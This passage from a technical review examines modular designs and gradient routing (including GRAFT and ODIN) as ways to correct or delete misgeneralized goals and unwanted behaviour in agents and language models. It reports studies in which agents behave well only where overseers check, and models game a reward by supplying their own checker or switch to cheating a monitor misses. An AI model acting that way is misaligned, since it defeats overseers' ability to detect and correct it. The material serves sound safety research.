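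After training on some of the tasks, the agent performed well on unseen combinations without further training. An agent that has learned to reach red targets under one scheme and green targets under another can therefore reach red targets under the second scheme. Replacing one target module with another changes what the agent seeks and leaves its other skills intact, as advocates of a replaceable goal hope.

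The conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers specified which modules each task should use and colour varied independently of everything else. If green targets had always been in the top right corner, the module for green targets could have learned to seek the corner, and swapping it in would have made the agent do the same. In another version, the agent tried out combinations of modules and kept the one that earned the most reward. This removes the need to specify the modules for each task, but it cannot distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward.

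Mendez and colleagues also trained simulated robot arms on 48 tasks that combined four arms, four objects and three kinds of obstacle. The modular agents learned fastest and used about 166,000 trainable parameters, compared with just over a million for separate single-task networks. But modules taken from earlier tasks gave extreme outputs that hindered further learning. The researchers had to change the training method, which often left the agent unable to perform new tasks without practice. So parts that work well in familiar combinations may need retraining before they work in a new one.

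Language models show a related limit. In tests on data-structure problems, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising skills in isolation was not enough for models to learn to combine them. Training on combined tasks also let the models practise how the skills interact.

Another approach gives each of an agent's needs its own module. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to keep several internal quantities at healthy levels, much as an animal balances hunger and thirst. A standard agent adds up the rewards for all its needs and learns from the total. In the modular agent, each module learned from the reward for one need and rated the possible actions, and the agent combined the ratings:

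Q(a) = Σ_i Q_i(a)

Suppose the food module rates going left at 3 and right at 1, while the water module rates them at 0 and 4. The totals are 3 and 5, so the agent goes right. If an engineer removes the water module, the agent goes left.

The modular agents needed less deliberately added randomness to explore, learned from less experience and coped better with disturbances. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) develops the same idea and links the benefits to the exploration that competing modules produce. Both papers test how well agents meet their needs, but not whether a module has learned a proxy for its need. If water was always under trees in training, the water module could learn to look for trees instead of water. Separate modules would then keep this error out of the agent's search for food, and removing the faulty module would be easy. But the designer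 has to supply a separate reward for each need, which is more information than a single total reward provides.

Separate weights do not guarantee separate learning either. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), a survey, reports a study by Chang and colleagues, which found that policy-gradient methods do not keep learning separate, although some single-step temporal-difference methods do. Temporal-difference methods, such as Q-learning, update an estimate from the estimate one step later. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust each decision according to rewards that other decisions also affected. The modules of an agent trained with PPO could therefore influence one another's learning even if they share no weights.

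### Planners that propose their own targets

Some planning agents have a generator, which proposes situations to aim for, and a planner, which chooses among them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the generator proposes a situation the agent cannot reach. In the paper's test game, an agent must collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster. Some proposed targets can never occur, such as a screen with no agent in it. Others are possible in the game but no longer reachable. For example, the agent cannot drop the sword after picking it up, so it can't return to a situation where it has no sword. A planner that accepts either kind of target can commit to a plan that will never work.

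Zhao and colleagues added a third part, an evaluator that learns how many steps the agent needs to get from its current situation s to a target g. After each move to a new situation s′, the evaluator updates its estimate:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The distance is zero on arrival and infinite if the episode ends first. If the target is unreachable, no situation counts as arrival, so repeated updates keep raising the estimated distance. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, and the planner can reject targets the agent is unlikely to reach in time.

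The evaluator must also train on targets that the agent never reaches. The usual shortcut is to treat situations from the agent's own past as if they had been its targets, but the agent did reach all of those. The researchers therefore took a quarter of the training targets from other episodes and another quarter from the generator's proposals.

In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) trained one planner, Skipper, on 50 layouts of the game and tested it on new layouts, some with less lava and some with more. About 3% of its generator's proposals were impossible and 5% were temporarily out of reach. Over 20 training runs, the evaluator significantly reduced how often Skipper pursued either kind of proposal, and Skipper succeeded more often on the new layouts.

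A second planner, LEAP, commits to a whole chain of subgoals and was more vulnerable to bad ones. If 8% of subgoals were bad and the errors were independent, a chain of five would contain at least one bad subgoal 34% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because LEAP searches for the shortest chain and an impossible subgoal can look like a good shortcut.

Zhao argues that the evaluator also reduces goal misgeneralization because it can reject "mis-generalized targets", but notes that the work was not built on the distinction between goal and capability failures. The argument is plausible for targets the agent cannot reach. But the update rule for D contains no reward, so the evaluator estimates only whether a target is attainable, not whether it is worth attaining. The end wall in CoinRun is attainable, so an accurate evaluator would accept it. The evaluator might even help an agent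 pursue a wrong but reachable target more effectively by preventing wasted effort. The experiments changed the layout and the amount of lava, but not the relation between the intended goal and a proxy, so they mainly tested competence.

The design does make the agent easier to inspect. In the Skipper and LEAP experiments, targets had the same form as the game's observations, so an engineer could see what the agent was aiming for before it got there.

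### The case for a replaceable goal

None of these designs reliably gives an agent the right goal when the reward is ambiguous. The more ambitious argument for separating an agent's parts is that engineers could then correct a wrong goal without rebuilding everything else. It has four premises:

- The agent's goal is in one identifiable part.
- Engineers can work out what goal that part contains and write in another.
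- The other parts will pursue the new goal competently.
- The new goal remains the right one in situations that the engineers did not foresee.

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an architecture that would satisfy the first premise by design. An actor uses a world model to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Designers write one part of this cost, the intrinsic cost, and training cannot change it. The other part comes from a trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost that will arise after the steps the agent simulates.

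This design has an advantage over the actor-critic agents in CoinRun, because the agent consults its cost function whenever it plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that touching the coin has a fixed cost of −10 and the agent simulates 20 steps ahead. Its critic was trained on the original levels, so it predicts a cost of −9 at the end wall and −4 in the middle of a level. If the coin is 10 steps away, a plan that reaches it has a lower cost (−10) than one that ends at the wall (−9), so the agent goes for the coin. If the coin is 40 steps away, no simulated plan reaches it. The best plan towards the coin ends mid-level at −4, so the agent goes to the wall instead.

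The fixed cost corrects the critic's error, but only as far ahead as the agent can simulate. The example also assumes that the cost function recognizes coins and that the world model correctly predicts contact with them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that LeCun's proposal does not solve the alignment problem. Nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable system behave well. It is easy to program a cost based on whether the agent touches a coin, but not one based on whether it is honest or kind. The agent's choices also depend on the trained critic, which may generalize from the fixed cost in ways the designers did not intend. Because further training cannot change the intrinsic cost, it also cannot correct any mistakes in it.

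### Redirecting a network that nobody divided

Engineers might not have to build a goal module if training produces something similar. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth suggests that capable networks may develop a general-purpose search process, which takes a target as input and looks for ways to reach it. If the network also represents concepts that people recognize, engineers could locate the search process and set the concept they want as its target. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search".

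An enforced boundary could help with the first half of this plan, because a designer who builds in a slot for the target already knows where it is. Someone would still have to do the second half, which is to identify the internal pattern that stands for the intended goal and check that it means the same thing in unfamiliar situations.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether such redirection is possible. It studied a network from Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze experiments, trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a small region near the top right corner. This was an ordinary convolutional network with no imposed modules. Mini and colleagues found that 11 channels in one of its middle layers, each a grid of activity, tracked the cheese's position. Editing the activity in these channels often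 let them send the mouse to a place they chose, without retraining the network.

This supports the hope that engineers can redirect an agent by changing a small part of it, and shows that they do not always need enforced modularity to do so. But the control was only partial, and the researchers describe the goal representations as redundant and spread through the network. The mouse's goal was sometimes the cheese and sometimes the corner, depending on the context, and editing the cheese channels did not remove its attraction to the corner.

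The intervention also arguably changed the network's information about the cheese more than its goal, because activity at a new position in those channels has much the same effect as moving the cheese there. That is enough to steer a mouse in a maze, but an agent that used the same information for several purposes could make other errors if it had a false belief about an object's location.

### Will the other parts follow?

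The CoinRun experiment casts doubt on the premise that the remaining parts will pursue a new goal. If an engineer replaced the critic, which seems the natural place for the goal, with a perfect one, the trained actor would still run to the right, because it contains its own proxy and does not use the critic to choose actions.

Agents that consult a value or cost module at every decision are more promising, since changing the module immediately affects their decisions. Even so, the robot modules of Mendez and colleagues needed further training when combined in new ways. A planner that has been used with only one value module may work poorly with another, especially if the new goal leads it into situations that its world model has rarely encountered. Replacing the value module may then turn a goal failure into a capability failure. That would often be safer, but engineers still wouldn't have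 the agent they wanted.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, lists goal misgeneralization among the dangers of training agents by reward. It proposes a "Scientist AI" with a world model that generates theories to explain observations and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. Neither component has goals of its own to pursue in the world, so the design omits the goal module rather than making it replaceable.

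If training did produce such a system, there would be no learned goal to misgeneralize. Its predictions could still rest on shortcuts. For example, a model trained only on levels where coins are beside walls could be wrong about what earns the reward. Goal misgeneralization could also return if someone used the system's answers to train or guide an agent, because that agent would need a goal.

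## Can training confine unwanted behaviour to a removable part?

Engineers who replace a goal module have to give it the right goal, but to delete a module they only need to know that it holds the unwanted behaviour. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the behaviour stays in one module, because shortcuts tend to extend through much of a network, as Tsoy and Konstantinov found. Gradient routing aims to confine the behaviour by controlling which training examples can change which parts of the network.

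### How gradient routing works

Gradient routing, as introduced earlier, leaves the network's computation of its output unchanged but multiplies each weight's update by a mask that depends on the example. For the weights θ_k of part k and training example i, the update is

θ_k ← θ_k − η · m_k(i) · ∂L_i/∂θ_k

where L_i is the error on the example, η sets the step size and m_k(i) is the mask. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 blocks the update.

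In their experiments, Cloud and colleagues masked the error signals that travel back between layers, not the weights themselves. A mask of 0 therefore also stops the error signal from reaching earlier layers by that path.

Their simplest example has two modules, an encoder that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. The researchers let the digits 0 to 4 update the encoder only through one half of the 32 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only through the other half. They also penalized large values, so that neither half would store more than it needed. To check the separation, they trained another decoder on the half meant for 5 to 9. It rebuilt those digits well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Training an ordinary encoder on only one of the two groups does not produce this separation, because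 the encoder still stores enough about the other group for a decoder to rebuild it.

After training, engineers can delete a part by setting its weights or its output to zero.

### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues first used this to control what an agent seeks in a 5 by 5 grid world. Each episode began with a diamond and a ghost on random squares. The agent was supposed to go to the diamond, and the episode ended when it reached either object or after 32 steps.

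The trainers could identify which target the agent had reached only if that target was under oversight, which happened with a fixed probability. The agent could see which targets were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only where the trainers would check.

The policy had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching either the diamond or the ghost. When the trainers knew which target the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. In other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert could act, which effectively deleted the ghost expert.

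They compared this with two ways of training a single expert. Filtering used only the episodes with a known outcome. Naive training used every episode, with a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for reaching any other target.

With 1% oversight, the diamond expert did better than both baselines. With 5%, it did about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight. The naive agent learned to avoid ghosts that were under oversight and visit nearby ghosts that were not. Filtering failed below 40% oversight, however long it ran. The episodes with known outcomes were not a random sample, because whether an outcome was known depended on where the agent went.

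The removal was imperfect, because the diamond expert still walked onto ghosts that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. At 10% oversight, an idealized agent that learned the true outcome of a random tenth of its episodes ended with a return about 0.2 higher than the diamond expert's, but it needed three to four times as much training to match it.

With two experts and a gate but no routing, the experts did not specialize reliably. When routing was added but the gate was fixed at an equal mixture, they specialized early in training and then tended to lose that specialization.

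This experiment comes close to testing goals, since both targets require the same skill and the score depends on which one the agent seeks. An important difference from CoinRun is that the diamond and the ghost were always on different squares, so a label could distinguish the two goals.

### Why a few labels can be enough

If trainers left out only the unwanted examples they had labelled, the network would still learn the behaviour from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues propose that gradient routing avoids this through absorption. In their account, labelled examples build features in the chosen part that also reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, so less error remains to train the rest of the network to do the same thing.

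A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this could work. Suppose a network adds the outputs of a retained part and a removable part, and the unwanted behaviour corresponds to a total output of 1. Each part is a path of two weights in series, as in the earlier two-feature example, and starts with an overall weight of 0.001. Labelled examples, a share f of the total, update only the removable part, while the others update both. If u is the overall weight of the retained part, v that of the removable part and r = 1 − u − v the remaining error, then

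du/dt = 2(1 − f) u r

dv/dt = 2 v r

If half the examples have labels, the logarithm of v grows twice as fast as the logarithm of u. Training ends with v ≈ 0.97 in the removable part and u ≈ 0.03 in the retained part, so deleting the removable part removes 97% of the behaviour. With labels on 10% of examples, the retained part ends up with 34% of the behaviour. With no labels, each part ends up with half.

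If only one part is active at a time and unlabelled examples go to the retained part, the error on those examples is 1 − u, whatever the removable part has learned. The retained part therefore learns the whole behaviour. DEMix, which has a separate expert for each type of text, works this way. Cloud and colleagues tested it on children's stories, aiming to remove the ability to predict stories about forests. Deleting the forest expert worked only when every forest story had a label. The stricter boundary was worse because absorption requires the parts to compute together as well as learn separately.

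The calculation does not explain why 1% oversight was enough to beat the baselines in the grid world. The gate probably helped, because once it had learned from labelled episodes to favour one expert on the way to a ghost, it could do the same in similar episodes without labels.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model in which the word "California" could update the middle layers only through a single number in the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the researchers had applied this restriction only to "California".

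Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unwanted learning ends up outside the removable part. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, and reserved a small part of it for Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

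They also tested for absorption directly by switching off the masks and measuring how strongly each text would change each part of the network. Spanish text changed the reserved part far more than English text did. The two languages differed only slightly in how much they changed the rest of the network, so update size does not fully explain the low leakage.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*) added modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to larger models. With complete labels, deleting a module had about the same effect as never training on its subject, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. With labels on only half the data, deleting modules worked clearly better than filtering out the labelled data in an 800-million-parameter model. After deletion, the model was as good at the removed subjects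 as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% after filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

These studies remove knowledge, but an agent with a wrong goal may have no knowledge that needs removing. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a target, from a disposition to use it for one target and not another. They expect dispositions to be easier to confine, because capabilities overlap. But after a part is deleted, the remaining parts must act in situations it used to handle. Further training would help them adapt, but it could also change the disposition again.

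### Removing behaviour that the reward encourages

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on behaviour. It covers cases where the reward favours the wrong thing and a monitor catches only some of the resulting misbehaviour. If developers try to correct this by subtracting reward whenever the monitor flags something, a model can learn forms of misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

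Their method, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone. It freezes a trained language model and adds two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, a retained adapter and a removable one. Training combines three kinds of update:

- If the monitor does not flag an attempt, both adapters learn from it.
- If the monitor flags an attempt, only the removable adapter learns from it, at double strength.
- In anchor updates, the model practises with only the retained adapter switched on, usually on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to misbehave.

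Doubling makes up for one adapter receiving no update. Without doubling, flagged behaviour would be reinforced more weakly than other behaviour, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty. Anchor updates prepare the model to work without the removable adapter, which the researchers delete at the end.

One test of GRAFT used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number and return its answer along with the program that checked it. Since the reward depended on the returned program, the model could earn the reward without solving the puzzle. A monitor always caught one type of cheating but never the others.

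| Model | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Ordinary training | Most |
| Reward penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| Same adapters and deletion, no routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could catch, but the model cheated in another way instead. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought this model honest. The model trained with GRAFT also improved at the real task. On puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, about the same as the best alternatives achieved.

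The 22% in the table is the most useful comparison for judging modularity. That model had the same two adapters, and one was removed in the same way, but both had learned from every attempt. Separating the adapters did little by itself, and most of the benefit came from controlling what each one learned.

Two of the other baselines encourage the unwanted behaviour during training and then remove the encouragement. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction, and preventative steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Both reduced cheating without eliminating it. But when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting, which adds no modules, did as well as GRAFT. Training on the anchor tasks alone taught no cheating but improved puzzle-solving only slightly.

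The removable adapter had learned to cheat in a way that generalized beyond the training puzzles. On a different set of programming problems, the model cheated in 39.6% of attempts before the adapter was deleted and 9.9% after, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Most of this cheating used a method that had not been possible in training. But in four of five formats that differed more from the training puzzles, the model cheated about as rarely as the starting model even before the deletion.

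### A larger model and some failures

Ward and colleagues also adapted the method to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded examples. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of programming agents at work. Half the records contained cheating, and a fifth of those had labels.

After GRAFT, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even though the prompt told it to. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. A model with the same adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved tasks correctly as often as the model trained on honest records.

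Each method had only one training run, so the differences may partly reflect chance. Even for this one model, cheating on none of 99 tasks is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%. Without the prompt, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the results were much less clear. The version without routing also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues add that ignoring the user's instruction to cheat is not necessarily desirable, and they treat the result only as evidence that the method can suppress a tendency.

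In six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced unwanted behaviour more than any alternative, but it often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Honest attempts update both adapters, so deleting one can also remove useful skill. In a harsher version of one task, the model tried to misbehave on every attempt and never practised the intended behaviour, so it had none to retain.

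Deleting the adapter can also fail to stop the misbehaviour. In one toy task, when the researchers changed which forms of misbehaviour the monitor could detect, the model still misbehaved about 60% of the time after the deletion. For removal to work, what the adapter learns from detected cases must also cover undetected ones, and nothing guarantees this. Without the anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy tasks, though Qwen3-8B did about as well with or without them.

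Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why GRAFT reduces misbehaviour that the monitor never flags. One is that the model may not try it. If attempts at a puzzle already earn full reward through detected cheating, an undetected method earns no more, so training does not favour it. This could explain the Qwen3-8B result, where undetected types of misbehaviour never became common, but not the fine-tuning result, where the examples were fixed in advance.

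Another possibility is inoculation, in which the removable adapter already makes undetected misbehaviour likely, so training on examples of it causes only small changes elsewhere. The remaining possibility is absorption, in which each such example mainly changes the removable adapter. The evidence for absorption here is weak, because update sizes differed less clearly between adapters than Shilov and colleagues had found.

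### Reward models with a removable head

Engineers can also divide the reward instead of the agent. They often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. People tend to prefer longer answers, so the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then learns to be wordy.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output heads, one for quality and one for length. In training, the sum of the two heads predicts the human choice. An added penalty pulls them apart:

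penalty = |ρ(quality head, length)| − ρ(length head, length)

where ρ is the correlation over a batch of answers. The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one. A further penalty pushes the two heads to use different directions in the features they share. The developers then discard the length head and train the language model on the quality head alone.

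| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by about one point. But the quality head was still wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter answer. One possible reason is that the penalty measures correlation across answers to many questions, so the head could still give a higher score to the longer of two answers to the same question.

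The language models trained on the quality head did better at a given length, as judged by GPT-4 and by eight students who didn't know which model wrote each answer. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token also helped, but less. Unlike the diversified heads discussed earlier, each of these heads has an assigned function, which is possible because tokens are easy to count. Chen and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem as a reason for supervising the length head.

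*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) later found limits to the two-head design when comparing it with a newer method. The design mainly shifted preferences towards medium-length answers, without favouring short ones more.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a language model with a length penalty. At the highest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. They used a simple penalty rather than separate heads, so they did not test the two-head design, but their theory covers any correction aimed at a single feature. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether such a correction has succeeded or has moved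 the problem elsewhere. Finding out requires training a model on the corrected reward and measuring what else changes. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to settle this.

### When no label distinguishes the proxy

All these corrections to the reward, like GRAFT, address reward misspecification. The cheating that Ward and colleagues removed scored well on their training reward. With goal misgeneralization, there may be no unwanted behaviour to label during training.

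In the original CoinRun levels, every successful attempt reaches the coin by heading right, so a monitor has no basis for flagging some successes and not others. Both adapters would learn from all of them, as in the unlabelled case of the calculation above, where each part ends up with half of the behaviour. Deleting one adapter would weaken the agent without changing its goal.

Adding a few levels that separate the coin from the wall would make it possible to label attempts, but GRAFT could then train the removable adapter to avoid the unwanted behaviour instead of confining that behaviour there. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a level with the coin in the middle. Four get the coin and earn 10. The monitor flags the other four, which run past the coin and earn 0. GRAFT scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average of the unflagged attempts at the same level,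 which here is 10. The four successes are average, so they change neither adapter. The four failures are 10 below average, so they train the removable adapter not to run past the coin, and deleting that adapter would remove what it learned.

The method works on cheating because flagged attempts to cheat earn a high reward, which strengthens the unwanted behaviour in the part that engineers will remove. To reproduce this in CoinRun, engineers would have to reward the agent for reaching the wall as well as the coin, and route the wall attempts to the removable part. This is essentially the grid-world design of Cloud and colleagues, with the wall in place of the ghost. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tries it on a standard test of goal misgeneralization.

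Such a design would also need levels in which the coin and the wall are apart, and training on these levels already fixes much of the problem without modules. Routing's ability to work with incomplete labels could still carry over. An engineer may know that an agent sometimes pursues a proxy but recognize it in only a small share of the relevant episodes, as in the grid world. A penalty could teach the agent to pursue the proxy only in episodes where the engineer can't recognize it, whereas routing doesn't reward the agent for making that distinction. The labelled episodes would still have to resemble the unlabelled ones closely enough for the removable part to absorb the behaviour from both.
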